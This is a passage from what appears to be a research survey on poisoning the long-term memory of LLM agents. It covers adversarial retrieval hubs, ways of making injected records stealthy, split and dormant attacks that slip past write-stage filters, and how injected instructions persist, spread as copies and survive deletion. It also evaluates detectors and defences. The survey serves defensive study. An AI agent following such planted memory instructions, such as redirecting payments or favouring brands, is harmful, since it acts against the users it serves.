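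The same filter almost failed on HotpotQA when the attacker had used outside queries, cutting the share only from 93% to 92%. The probes were stored documents, while the injected vectors lay among the questions, so the probes rarely retrieved them. The share fell from 81% to 68% on Natural Questions and from 39% to 17% on MS MARCO. Probing with real user questions might close this gap, since those questions would lie near the injected vectors, but Li and colleagues did not test that.

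*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that counts how often each item appears in the results of test queries, which can include real ones. It gives more weight to high-ranking appearances and compares each item's total with the median. It also checks whether an item appears for many unrelated clusters of queries and still appears after small changes to the queries. In each of two image collections of about 5,000 items with ten planted hubs, nine of the hubs were among the ten most suspicious items, and all ten were in the top 20. The scanner also found all five hubs planted in a collection of financial text.

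Habler and colleagues then scanned a million ordinary web passages to see how many false alarms to expect. None scored above 10, while the planted hubs in the earlier tests had scored 13 to 17. The comparison is encouraging but indirect, because the planted hubs came from much smaller collections. The basic count separated hubs from genuine items perfectly when hubs were at most 2% of the collection, but less well at 10%, especially on program code. An agent's memory may hold only a hundred records, so ten injected ones would make up 10% of it.

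Scanning leaves a period in which a new hub can act before the next scan. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, instead test each document before adding it to the database. Their score is an estimate of query coverage, calculated over M fixed test queries:

h(d) = (number of test queries for which d would reach the top k) / M

One check ran 5,571 test queries on 100,000 documents and held back any document that would reach the top ten for about four or more of those queries. It caught every universal hub (a record retrieved for almost any query) that was inserted as a vector in the test, and wrongly held back about 1% of ordinary documents. It added about 3% to the time needed to process a document.

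However, the test also held back 86% of natural hubs, because a genuine document that answers many queries gets the same kind of score. This could be a serious problem in agent memory. A record that the user wants short answers in British English is relevant to nearly every request, and an agent that held it back would lose one of its most useful memories. Pathak and Sharma suggest using a document's source to decide these cases, but they did not build a system that combines the two checks.

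The two papers differ on whether it helps to look for hubs topic by topic. Habler and colleagues found that a scan of the whole collection missed all ten topic-specific hubs, while a scan limited to the topic found them all. Pathak and Sharma found no benefit from scoring each topic separately. The results probably differ because the two systems raise alarms differently. Habler and colleagues reviewed a fixed number of items, and 15 harmless hubs had filled the list. Pathak and Sharma used a fixed threshold, so a document's result did not depend on how many others scored higher. They found one exception, a small, isolated topic with few test queries, where a hub could go undetected by both kinds of check.

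### From inserted vectors to agent memories

Li and colleagues' attacker inserts a vector directly and then attaches any text to it. Agent memories normally compute the vector from the text. In the attacks that Yang and colleagues study, for example, the encoder embeds whatever text the memory system has written. To create a hub this way, an attacker would need text that still has a central embedding after the memory system has changed it.

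Such text is hard to produce even without a memory writer. Ben-Tov and Sharif had full access to nine encoders. They used an automated search to write passages for each one and added them to the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. A single passage aimed at queries on all subjects reached the top ten for none of about 7,000 new queries. With 100 passages, at least one reached the top ten for 5% to 20% of queries on most encoders.

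The same method did far better when it targeted a single subject. Ten passages aimed at one concept, such as Harry Potter, reached the top ten for more than half of new queries about it on six of the nine encoders. For these targets, the text achieved most of what an ideal vector would have. The weak results across all subjects are therefore probably due in large part to the small number of passages, since 100 passages cannot cover thousands of clusters. Li and colleagues inserted hundreds of times as many vectors into the same dataset.

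Results for Contriever alone may exaggerate the danger to an agent that uses a different encoder. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found that an older search method could attack Contriever without sample queries, using passages equal to 0.01% of the collection, but the passages did not transfer to other encoders. Ben-Tov and Sharif found Contriever unusually vulnerable, and Li and colleagues' attack took the most places on HotpotQA and MS MARCO when the encoder was Contriever.

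Rewriting is another obstacle. Pathak and Sharma converted some of their hubs into text whose embeddings stayed close to the intended vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.86. But the text was a string of unrelated words. A memory writer that extracts facts would keep little of it, and any paraphrase would change the embedding. Chen and colleagues' tuned triggers, which also depended on exact wording, almost stopped working once Mem0 had rewritten them. No published test has measured how rewriting affects a hub.

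Studies of agent memory instead report attacks that affect a narrower range of queries. In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a single interaction to plant a record that steered later answers on a chosen topic without affecting queries on other topics. The false preferences that Pulipaka and colleagues tested also rarely came up in unrelated conversations.

How often the false instructions about agent actions were retrieved depended on the retrieval method. A model that picked memories for relevance chose these instructions in only 13% to 18% of unrelated tasks, while a vector search over a small store usually returned them for such tasks too.

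Li and colleagues' result would apply more directly to an agent that imports a ready-made memory store with its vectors. They showed that this route works for public datasets that come with embeddings, where injected vectors filled 71% to 76% of the top-10 places. The theory also suggests that injected vectors would more easily fill the top results in a smaller store. A personal agent with a few hundred records on a handful of subjects has fewer clusters to cover and fewer neighbours to outrank, so a few vectors might be enough.

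The operator of such an agent can remedy this simply by discarding the imported vectors and computing new ones from the text. An injected record's embedding would then reflect its text, and the record would be ranked like any other. Li and colleagues consider re-embedding effective but too expensive to do often. They estimate that it would cost $166 to $1,079 for 138 million documents, depending on the encoder. At those prices, re-embedding 10,000 records of similar length would cost less than ten cents.

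## Resemblance to genuine entries

An operator who can tell an injected record from genuine ones can delete it, however highly it ranks in retrieval. Stealth is how hard it is to tell them apart. Papers use the word for several properties, and a record can have one without the others.

### Four senses of stealth

A record is stealthy in its text if it reads like an ordinary sentence. It is stealthy in its vector if its embedding lies among those of genuine records. It is stealthy in use if ordinary queries don't retrieve it, so it doesn't come up in daily work or routine testing. It is stealthy in content if someone who reads only that record sees nothing harmful, because the harm depends on a later request or on other records.

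The false preference for KitchenAid mixers that Pulipaka and colleagues tested is fluent and looks harmless, and its vector presumably lies near those of other things the user has said about cooking. But an ordinary conversation about mixers will usually retrieve it, so it isn't silent in use. A record with a tuned trigger, by contrast, stays silent until someone uses the trigger, but it is retrieved because its vector lies apart from the genuine ones. The table shows how the four senses apply to these two attacks and two others described earlier, judging from how each attack works.

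| Injected record | Normal text | Vector among genuine ones | Silent on ordinary queries | Harmless when read alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False brand preference | Yes | Probably | Only off its topic | Yes |
| Record with a tuned trigger | Partly | No, by design | Yes | Often not |
| MINJA record that swaps two patients | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Universal hub converted into text | No | At the centre, where few genuine ones lie | No | Unreadable |

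### What perplexity filters measure

A perplexity filter tests only whether the text reads normally. For a text of n tokens w₁ to wₙ,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × [log p(w₁) + … + log p(wₙ)] )

where p(wᵢ) is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. A string of unrelated words scores high. A fluent sentence scores low whether it is true or false.

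Filters have performed poorly in tests, as this would suggest. Zang and colleagues put a perplexity filter between the agent's tools and its memory, and it had little effect on their attack. In *A-MemGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a perplexity filter against MINJA on a question-answering agent. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 68.9% of cases with the filter and 66.7% without it. *SMSR* (2026) describes a false company policy, written in fluent prose without any blacklisted words, that got past a rule-based filter every time.

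In agent memory, a perplexity filter can also do more damage to genuine records than to injected ones. Gao and colleagues, who created the second benchmark named *MemPoison*, found that a perplexity threshold reduced end-to-end use of injected records only from 62.6% to 58.6%, while accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 94.4% to 61.3%. Genuine agent memories are full of web addresses, server names and code, to which language models assign low probability, whereas the injected records were natural sentences.

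### Screening by a language model

Language models can filter text by its meaning, but the results depend on what they check for. Zang and colleagues tested two such filters on tool output. Without a defence, the agent followed the attacker's aim in 67–73% of cases, depending on the setting. Llama Guard, a general classifier for unsafe content, lowered this to 59–63%. A detector that used GPT-5.4 to check for attempts to manipulate long-term memory lowered it to 51–57%. The attacker had not adapted the text to either filter.

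*Utility Under Attack* (2026) tests false statements that contain no instructions. They made up 1.2% of the store and cut accuracy on LongMemEval, a public memory benchmark, from 85% to 30%. Content screening rejected none of the 360 false memories. A plain false statement has no signs of manipulation for a screen to detect, so rejecting it would require checking whether it is true.

Wei and colleagues support a similar point by citing *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024), a general benchmark of attacks on agents, in which detectors based on language models missed 66% of poisoned memory entries. But memory poisoning was the least effective type of attack in that benchmark, with an average success rate of 7.92%, so many of the missed entries may have done nothing. In their own tests, Wei and colleagues had a language model edit suspicious content out of the retrieved records. MINJA's success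 rate fell only from 66.7% to 56.7% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66.3% to 60% with Llama-3.1-8B.

Gao and colleagues had much better results with a small model, Qwen3-8B, as the judge. It saw each candidate record, a label for its source and a summary of the existing memory, and it reduced end-to-end use from 62.6% to 17.8%. The extra context probably helped, but the attacks were also easier to spot. The texts came from a fixed benchmark, not from a search tuned against memory systems, and the published examples openly name an outside address. The judge was also strict. Gao and colleagues aimed to set its threshold so that it kept 85% of genuine memories, and a user might not accept losing the other 15%.

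### Scanning documents and scanning the store

The detection results of Pulipaka and colleagues look excellent compared with those of the detector that Zang and colleagues tested. Their best document scanner, described earlier, missed few injected instructions. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that take as input a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. The probes separated documents containing an injection from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99, depending on the model.

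AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen injected document scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. As few as 125 training documents were enough for an AUROC above 0.95. But a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that most alarms are correct. If one document in 1,000 contains an injection, a probe that flags 95% of injected documents and 1% of benign ones would raise about 11 alarms per 1,000 documents, and only about one would be real.

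Probes trained on one model also did no better than guessing on another, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.54. The AUROC rose to 0.74–0.85 when Pulipaka and colleagues first rotated one model's activations to line up with the other's. A company that uses a hosted model usually can't see the model's activations, so only the provider could run such a probe.

The attacks differ enough to explain much of the gap between the two studies. Pulipaka and colleagues test reusable texts, which give a detector a recurring pattern to find, whereas Zang and colleagues write a new text for each task and revise it up to 50 times. Zang and colleagues also report how often the agent followed the attacker, which is a different measure from how often a detector raised an alarm.

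The scanner and the probes both examine the incoming document, which contains an instruction to save something. Pulipaka and colleagues think the probes pick up how the model processes this instruction. The memory writer then stores a much shorter record without the instruction, such as a statement that the user prefers a certain brand. The same scanner would find little to flag in the store later. If detection fails while the agent is reading, the operator needs a different kind of test to find the record afterward.

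### Outlier tests

A simple outlier test flags a record whose vector lies further than some threshold from every cluster of genuine records. An attacker with a tuned trigger cannot easily evade this test, because the injected record depends on its distance from genuine ones for retrieval. Moving it closer makes it harder to detect but also makes it easier for genuine records to outrank it.

*MEMSAD* (2026) describes a detector of this kind and argues that it complements text screening. An attacker who rewords a command in innocent language may fool a model that reads the text, but the detector can still help, though only if the command's vector was unusual before the rewording and remains so.

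Many injected records have ordinary vectors. Wei and colleagues compared records of harmless and malicious agent interactions and found their embeddings largely indistinguishable. In a web-browsing scenario, the similarity between queries and retrieved records peaked near 0.95, and harmless and malicious records fell within the same narrow range. Injected and genuine records on the same topic both have to resemble the user's requests to be retrieved.

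Genuine records can also be outliers. The first time a user mentions buying a boat, for example, nothing else in the store is about boats. Gao and colleagues tested a filter that scores how many of a record's words and addresses are new to the store. It reduced end-to-end use only from 62.6% to 43.4%.

### Records that are harmful only together

The tests so far judge one record at a time. Gao and colleagues built their benchmark of 1,227 cases to find out what such tests miss. In 353 cases, the attacker puts the whole falsehood openly in a single record. In 253, the attacker splits it across several records that each look plausible. For example, the attacker might write in one record that there are two deployment environments, in another that the newer one is faster, and in a third that the newer one is at an address which belongs to the attacker. In the remaining 621, a single record stays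 dormant until a condition arises, such as the agent preparing a month-end report.

The cases were run on ten models and three simple forms of memory, with k = 3. The search ranked records by shared words rather than by embedding. The table shows end-to-end use rates.

| Defence | Single open record (%) | Split across records (%) | Dormant record (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
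| Consistency check | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Novelty filter | 41.1 | 20.4 | 54.1 |
| Language-model judge | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that write-stage defences have a structural blind spot for split and dormant attacks, but the evidence is stronger for split attacks. The judge cut successful attacks by about three quarters for dormant records, slightly more than for open ones, but by only 57% for split records. This makes sense because a dormant record often states both its condition and its harmful action, as in a rule to copy every month-end report to an outside address, which might worry anyone who read it.

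The consistency check compares each new record with trusted ones already in the store, looking for shared words, conflicting addresses and language that signals an update. A record that shares no words with any trusted record can never reach the check's threshold, so a false statement about a new subject always passes. Genuine updates, such as a new address after a move, have many of the features that the check penalises.

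The benchmark's accuracy figures don't reflect this drawback. Accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed at 93.7% with the consistency check, but the store in those tests held only background records, which the check admits automatically. When Gao and colleagues tried rejecting every update, use of the injected content dropped to 3.7%, but when a task depended on a genuine update, the agent got it right only 2.2% of the time.

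#### The price of splitting

Splitting a falsehood across several records makes it harder to detect but also harder to retrieve, since the search has to return all the pieces at once. If each of three pieces had an independent 80% chance of retrieval, all three would appear only 51% of the time (0.8³). Pieces on the same subject tend to be retrieved together, which improves the attacker's odds.

In the tests with write-stage defences, 38.6% of split attacks reached the store but failed because the search did not return every piece. When the search returned the whole attack, the agent used it in 86% of cases for split records, 54% for dormant ones and 37% for open ones.

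This explains why the success of split attacks rose most steeply from about k = 2. Accuracy on ordinary tasks was very low when the agent retrieved nothing, but it changed little once k was at least 1. In this benchmark, a very small k would therefore have blocked most split attacks with little loss of accuracy, though an agent whose tasks draw on several memories would lose more.

Competition from other records also lowers the success rate of split attacks the most. Gao and colleagues repeated the test on Mem0 with an encoder and GPT-5. When the history grew from 50 to 500 records, the success rate fell from 38% to 8% for split attacks, from 21% to 12% for open records, and from 51% to 32% for dormant ones.

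#### Testing records by their effect

If the harm does not show in a record's text, an operator can remove the record and see whether the agent's answer changes. *DriftGuard* (2026) argues for measuring each retrieved memory's causal contribution while the agent is running, instead of flagging suspicious content. *MemAudit* (2026) uses removal tests after harm has occurred, together with a search for structural anomalies, to rank the memories an operator should delete. It reports a large drop in MINJA's success after the deletions.

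Gao and colleagues used removal to study how split records work together. They scored how closely each answer matched the attacker's target and measured how far the score dropped when they removed record i, record j or both:

interaction = drop(i) + drop(j) − drop(i and j)

The interaction is positive if the attack needs both records, because removing either one does as much as removing both. If either record is enough alone, removing one changes nothing and the interaction is negative. Removing both records caused an average drop of 0.478, and the interaction was 0.176, which implies an average drop of about 0.33 for removing one record, more than the 0.266 measured for open records.

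When an attack is split across several records, each piece can look harmless on its own but still have a large, measurable effect, so removing one record at a time should often expose the attack. Attacks that plant several interchangeable copies are harder to find this way, because the operator would have to remove all the copies at once. Five retrieved records form 10 possible pairs and 10 possible triples, and each test requires another run of the model.

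### Comparing reasoning from different memories

Wei and colleagues' defence, A-MemGuard, relies on disagreement between memories. It has the agent work out how it would handle the request using each retrieved memory separately. From each answer it extracts a chain of entities and relationships, called a reasoning path. A language model then condenses the paths into one consensus plan and checks each path against it. The agent discards any memory whose path disagrees with the consensus and saves that path in a second store as a lesson. Before acting, it compares its final plan with the stored lessons.

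An injected record may resemble genuine ones in its text and vector but still lead to a different plan. For example, a rule to prioritise emails that look urgent seems sensible by itself, but when applied to a phishing email, it leads to a different action than the user's other memories would. As evidence, Wei and colleagues extracted relationships from harmless and malicious interactions in 17 scenarios and found that the two groups shared less than 1% of these relationships on average. The comparison has no baseline, and two groups of harmless interactions might also share very few exact relationships.

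A-MemGuard cut the retrieval success rate of Chen and colleagues' triggered attack on a medical agent from 100% to about 2% or less. The abstract's claimed reduction of "over 95%" fits this figure better than the end-to-end success rates, which fell from 100% to between 6% and 36%. On a question-answering agent, the end-to-end rates fell from 28–54% to 18–43%. Some of the remaining successes may be ordinary mistakes. Even without a defence, the end-to-end rate on that agent was higher than the retrieval rate, so the agent sometimes gave the attacker's answer without retrieving an injected record. A-MemGuard also reduced MINJA's success rate from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama-3.1-8B.

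The defence raised the medical agent's token use from about 3,600 to 7,800. Its effect on the agent's ordinary accuracy ranged from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 11.7.

A consensus needs enough genuine memories to form a majority. Wei and colleagues varied k on the medical agent with a Llama model:

| Records retrieved (k) | End-to-end use (%) | Accuracy on ordinary tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.13 | 46.80 |
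| 4 | 36.17 | 63.82 |
| 6 | 27.65 | 64.81 |
| 8 | 4.25 | 65.95 |

Retrieving more records helps the consensus check but makes it more likely that all the pieces of a split attack are retrieved together, so defending against split attacks favors retrieving fewer. A-MemGuard might not catch the pieces, since it reasons from one memory at a time and each piece alone could lead to a harmless plan. Wei and colleagues did not test this. When only one record is retrieved (k = 1), the check has nothing to compare it with, and the version of A-MemGuard in *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of memory poisoning, skips the check.

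The check can also fail when more than half of the k retrieved records are injected and agree with one another. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, reports that A-MemGuard fails against an attack that floods the store with consistent forged entries. Wei and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of the memory is malicious, which rules out such a flood.

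Zang and colleagues later tested A-MemGuard against their own attack. Although the attacker knew nothing about the defence, end-to-end use fell only from 67–73% to 51–57%, the same range as with their dedicated detector. One likely reason is that many of the false records concerned a single fact, such as the budget for a party. If the search returns the true budget, the false one and three unrelated memories, the vote on the budget is tied at one each.

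Merging conflicting memories was the strongest of the eight defences that Zang and colleagues tried, and it reduced end-to-end use to 41–48%. It compares records about the same fact, so it needs no majority, but it does need a genuine record on the subject. The stores they tested always contained the correct answer, which may not be true of a real user's memory.

### Whether wide reach gives a record away

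The more queries a record answers, the more often it appears in search results, and the scanners for hubs described earlier use this to find them. The idea can be generalised into an argument that an attacker must choose between reach and stealth:

1. A record with wide query coverage appears in the results of many searches.
2. An operator can count how often each record appears.
3. Few genuine records appear as often.
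4. A widely retrieved injected record therefore stands out, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to accept narrow coverage.

The first premise follows from the definition of coverage, provided that the searches are the ones the user makes. Triggered records don't contradict it, but they show how little the conclusion rules out. Such a record has almost no coverage of ordinary queries but can still do serious harm on the few occasions when someone uses the trigger, so the attacker may not need broad coverage. If one query in 1,000 contained the trigger, a random sample of 500 test queries would miss the record 61% of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰).

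The second premise depends on the test queries. Counting retrievals works only if these queries resemble the user's requests, which is why one hub filter failed against vectors built from outside queries. An operator could avoid this problem by logging real searches, but the log would identify a widely retrieved record only after it had reached the model many times.

The third premise is the weakest for personal agents. A user's profile contains facts that are relevant to nearly everything, such as a preferred language, a job or a disability. Published studies do not appear to have measured how often agents retrieve such records, but a useful memory system should retrieve them often. In a small store, the agent retrieves every record frequently anyway.

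An attacker can exploit this by making the injected record look like part of the profile. The false instructions about agent actions that Pulipaka and colleagues tested came close to this, since vector search returned them for nearly every task. A genuine rule about how the user likes work delivered would probably be returned just as often, so an operator would expect a record like this to appear across many tasks.

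The argument is therefore sound for large document collections, where few genuine texts answer unrelated questions. In a personal memory, a high count is a reason to check where a record came from, but it can't show that the record is false.

A false record with wide reach can also be discovered without any counting, because the user has a chance to notice it each time the agent acts on it. If that chance were 2% each time, the user would have an 18% chance of catching the record within 10 uses and an 87% chance within 100. The chance per use depends on the harm. A user is likely to notice a payment to the wrong account quickly, but might never notice a recommendation that favours one brand of mixer.

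## Persistence across sessions

An injected record can lose its influence even if nobody notices it. Each session adds entries that compete with it for retrieval, memory software merges and rewrites entries, and some systems rank old entries lower. Papers on memory poisoning use "persistence" for several outcomes, and a high figure for one is little evidence of the others.

### Four meanings of persistence

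Suppose an agent saves a false rule about where to send invoices. Six months later, the rule may still be in an old session log. It has then persisted in storage, but it does no harm if searches never return the log. If a search returns the rule whenever the user mentions invoices, the rule also persists in retrieval. Its content spreads if the agent sends an invoice to the false address and saves a note about it, since a second record then contains the address. The effect recurs if the agent keeps sending invoices there.

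Injected content can be stored without being retrieved, retrieved without spreading to other entries, and spread without visibly affecting the agent. Yang and colleagues tested this with plain, untuned texts. Graphiti stored the attacker's text in 98% of runs but returned it in only 33% of later sessions. When Mem0 returned injected content, it returned only the original entries 78% of the time, with no sign of spreading. On A-MEM, at least one copy came back in about 36% of later sessions, but the agent followed the attacker's aim in only 21%, so in at least 15% of sessions the content had spread and reached the model without any visible effect.

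Spreading is also optional. A single record that the agent reads in every session can keep changing its behaviour without ever producing a copy.

### Following one text through many sessions

MemoryDojo, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, offers the most detailed evidence on all four. It contains 155 sequences of tasks, called trajectories, with one task per session. The tasks come from AgentDojo, an older benchmark for prompt injection, and cover office work, travel, banking and Slack messages.

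Ninety-three of the trajectories stay within one field and last 3 to 35 sessions. Another 31 mix all four fields and last 5 to 60 sessions. The remaining 31 reuse the mixed sequences but begin with a long history of harmless conversation.

The attacker's text appears once, at the end of a tool result, normally in the first session. In banking, the attacker wants a $10 transfer to a particular account, and in travel, a recommendation for a particular hotel.

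Yang and colleagues tell original records from copies by comparing the store just before and just after the session with the injected text. They count an entry as original if that session's write created or changed it and it carries the attacker's meaning. An entry that acquires the meaning later counts as a copy, even if it began as a genuine record. They can then sort the later sessions that retrieved injected content by whether they retrieved only originals, only copies, or both.

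When a session ends, the text passed to the memory system leaves out the memories that the agent retrieved, which probably limits the number of copies. A record is copied only if the agent repeats it or acts on it, or if the memory system works it into another entry. Agents that save their whole context might spread injected content faster.

The table shows results for tuned texts on the single-field trajectories, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the model. The column on copies gives the retrieval rate multiplied by the share of those retrievals that included a copy.

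| Memory system | Written (% of runs) | Retrieved (% of later sessions) | Copy retrieved (% of later sessions) | Used, end to end (% of later sessions) | Used at least once (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9 | 93.4 | 58.7 | 44.0 | 71.0 |
| Memora | 98.9 | 92.8 | 48.5 | 29.8 | 66.7 |
| Letta | 95.7 | 72.2 | 38.6 | 46.3 | 50.5 |
| Mem0 | 77.4 | 71.7 | 33.0 | 21.0 | 39.8 |
| Graphiti | 100.0 | 30.6 | 11.4 | 9.3 | 30.1 |

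### Why the systems differ

Graphiti stores each session whole as an episode, but its search returns up to ten relationships and no episodes. The attacker's text is therefore always in the store, but it reaches the model only if the extraction step turned it into a relationship. An instruction about how to handle future tasks is hard to express as a relationship, which may be why so much of it gets lost. Tuning the text didn't help, since plain texts had a slightly higher retrieval rate (33.4%) than tuned ones. A developer who set the search to return episodes as well could lose most of this protection.

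Memora is an example. It also keeps whole episodes, but its search follows links from the facts it finds to the episodes they came from. Yang and colleagues trace one search that returned 12 facts and seven linked episodes. The search returned the episode containing the attacker's text because a harmless fact from the same session matched the query, even though the episode itself did not.

If an episode has linked facts f₁ to fₙ, and c is the score a fact needs to be among the results, the episode can reach the model whenever

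max( s(f₁), …, s(fₙ) ) > c

A query that matches any fact from the session can then retrieve the injected text too. An attacker therefore benefits if the agent reads the text during a long, useful task, which leaves many facts that later queries will match. A-MEM has a similar weakness. It stores each session as one note that can retain much of the original text, so a query about any part of the session can also retrieve the attacker's sentence.

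In Letta, text in a core block reaches the model without a search. In one run shown by Yang and colleagues, the first session's write stored the attacker's email instruction in both a core block and searchable storage. Before session 20, that core block was still at the top of the memories passed to the agent.

The mixed trajectories test this explanation, because a core block should appear whatever the task is about. On Letta, the agent received injected content in 58% of tasks within the attacker's chosen field and 55% of tasks outside it. On Graphiti, which has to find a match, the figures were 30% and 8%.

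Core memory also makes the outcome close to all or nothing. With tuned texts, Letta's agent followed the attacker at least once in about half of runs, and in 46% of later sessions across all runs, so when the attack worked at all in a run, it must have worked in most of that run's later sessions.

### How injected content spreads

Tuned texts spread more than plain ones. Among sessions that retrieved injected content, the share with at least one copy was higher for tuned texts on all five systems, by 15 percentage points on Memora, 31 on Letta and 22 on average. Fewer sessions retrieved copies without any original: 18% of those that retrieved injected content on Graphiti and under 1% on Letta, where the original usually remains visible to the agent.

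Yang and colleagues suggest that several records with the same instruction make it look like an established requirement, so the agent becomes more willing to follow it. It is at least as likely that obedience produces the copies, because the memory system saves a transcript of the agent following the instruction. Agents obey tuned texts more often, so these texts should leave more copies even if the copies don't make the agent more willing to obey. The two effects could also reinforce each other. Separating them would require an experiment that removes the copies and leaves the original in place.

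Lin and colleagues describe related work on "Zombie Agents", which examines how later memory updates can renew an injected text and sustain unauthorised behaviour. This renewal is a problem for any defence that relies on records fading with age, because the new copy has a new date.

### Distance, timing and earlier history

On the mixed trajectories, which run for up to 60 sessions, the attack weakened over time on four of the five systems. Their end-to-end use rates were lower more than 30 sessions after the injection than in the first ten, and their retrieval rates mostly fell too. On the fifth system, Letta, the use rate stayed near 15% and the retrieval rate stayed above 50%.

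The evidence for the longest distances is limited. Only six of the 31 mixed trajectories last more than 30 sessions, so the last part of the curve is based on those six task sequences, each run with four different attacker aims. These sequences could differ from the shorter ones in ways unrelated to the age of the injected record.

Yang and colleagues also moved the injection to the middle of the single-field trajectories, when the store already held records of similar work. Retrieval fell on every system, from 72% to 66% of later sessions on Mem0, from 93% to 79% on A-MEM, from 93% to 70% on Memora, from 31% to 11% on Graphiti, and from 72% to 30% on Letta. End-to-end use fell from 46% to under 7% on Letta but rose from 21% to 25% on Mem0.

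The long history was the hardest test for the attacker. Before the first task, each memory system processed an average of 48 recorded conversations, about 500 messages in all. The table compares the same mixed tasks with and without that history, again using tuned texts.

| Memory system | Retrieved, no history (%) | Retrieved, after history (%) | Used, no history (%) | Used, after history (%) | Used at least once, after history (% of runs) |
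|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0 | 38.0 | 8.2 | 4.7 | 31.5 |
| Memora | 74.4 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 5.3 | 45.2 |
| Letta | 55.7 | 7.9 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mem0 | 38.0 | 19.4 | 6.4 | 2.6 | 21.8 |
| Graphiti | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 12.9 |

The rate of successful writes barely changed, so the history mainly affected retrieval. Even so, four of the five systems showed later effects, and on Memora the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of runs. At a rate of 5% per session, an attack still has many chances to succeed against a user with dozens of sessions.

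The most striking change is on Letta, where retrieval fell from 55.66% to 7.94% of later sessions, although the text was still somewhere in the store in 96% of runs. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories influence what Letta promotes to its core blocks and how it summarises new material. If so, text injected while a core block is empty may stay there indefinitely, while text injected later may never be promoted. The mid-trajectory result fits this explanation. A Letta agent would then be most exposed when it is new, and a test on a well-used store would miss this.

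The history consisted of everyday conversations, whereas the later tasks included paying bills and booking travel. Fifty earlier sessions of such tasks might have competed more strongly with the injected record.

### Ageing and merging

*Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, uses "forgetting" for methods that make a memory less likely to appear, or less detailed, while some form of it stays in the store. It distinguishes this from deleting, which changes what remains stored, active or recoverable. An injected record that is only forgotten can persist in storage long after it has stopped mattering, and it may come back if the ranking changes.

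Recency weighting is a common way to forget. A simple version multiplies each record's similarity by a factor that shrinks with age:

score = λᵃ × cos(q, r)

where a is the number of sessions since the system wrote the record and λ is slightly below 1. With λ = 0.998, a record loses about 18% of its score in 100 sessions, so an injected record with a similarity of 0.80 drops to 0.65. A new record on another subject, at 0.30, is still no threat to it. A new record on the same subject, at 0.70, now outranks it and would not have done so before.

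Zang and colleagues found the same pattern when they added 100 later sessions to agents that used recency weighting. Without the weighting or the extra sessions, the agents followed the attacker in 67–73% of cases. With both, the rate fell to 57–66% when the new sessions concerned other subjects and 49–59% when they concerned the same subject. Zang and colleagues do not report results for the extra sessions without the weighting, so some of the decline may come from having more competing records.

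Recency weighting can also help the attacker. In these tests the correct answers were stored before the injected record, so the weighting discounts them at least as heavily as the false one. Any genuine fact that the user mentioned once, long ago, is at the same disadvantage against a newer false record. Lin and colleagues add that systems which retain records according to recency or frequency of access may keep injected entries and discard legitimate ones. Retention by frequency of access would favor a record that the search returns often.

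A record can outlast its own expiry date. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) gives the example of a document with a payment instruction valid only until 30 June. If the memory writer keeps the account details but drops the date, the agent may apply the instruction to an invoice in July, because the stored record no longer shows that it has expired.

Merging conflicting entries acts on what records claim, regardless of when they arrived. In tests by Zang and colleagues, it cut end-to-end use of injected records to 41–48%. Most of the effect seems to occur at retrieval, before the model sees the records, because the retrieval success rate also fell, from 86–99% to 56–69%. But a merge has to choose a version, and a rule that prefers the newest, which is sensible when people change jobs or move house, would favour the attacker whenever the false record came last.

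### Changing the encoder

An operator who switches to a new encoder has to recompute every embedding, which changes where the records lie in the embedding space but not their text. Recomputing removes any vector that an attacker inserted directly, and it may weaken a trigger tuned to the old encoder. Plainly worded false statements should mostly remain retrievable, because any good encoder will place them near questions on the same subject.

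No published test appears to re-embed a poisoned store and measure the result. In the closest test, Zang and colleagues tuned texts on some pairings of language model and encoder and tried them on others. When both the model and the encoder were new, the search still returned an injected record in 89–91% of cases, and the agent followed it in 73–74%, rates about as high as for the pairings used in tuning. This differs from re-embedding an existing store, because the new encoder had embedded the records from the start and the language model that wrote them had also changed.

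### Deleting a record and its copies

The MemoryDojo figures suggest that deleting an injected record could leave retrievable copies of it in memory. At least one copy was retrieved in 59% of later sessions on A-MEM and 11% on Graphiti. Deleting only the original entries just before each search would not have removed those copies from the results, and some might have moved up into the freed places.

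Software also leaves its own copies. In a test described in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a language model derived 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns, and any of those memories could paraphrase a message that the user later deletes. Deleted vectors can remain in index files, and deleted text can remain in backups. Version 2.2.1 of Mem0 writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table. These leftovers matter a great deal for privacy. For poisoning, they are less dangerous than a summary that the agent still searches, because they do no harm unless something brings them back into use.

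In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested that case with secrets instead of false statements. They gave an agent a made-up code, built a summary of its memory, and then deleted the original message. When asked a single direct question, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still output the code in about two thirds of cases. Matched agents that had not received the code never produced it.

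The set-up nearly guaranteed the main result, because the summary joined the original messages word for word and the model saw all of it. In a more informative second test, Saleh and colleagues removed every complete copy of the code but left its parts in separate records, along with a rule for combining them. Three models rebuilt the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases. An injected falsehood split across several records could presumably survive the removal of every complete copy in the same way.

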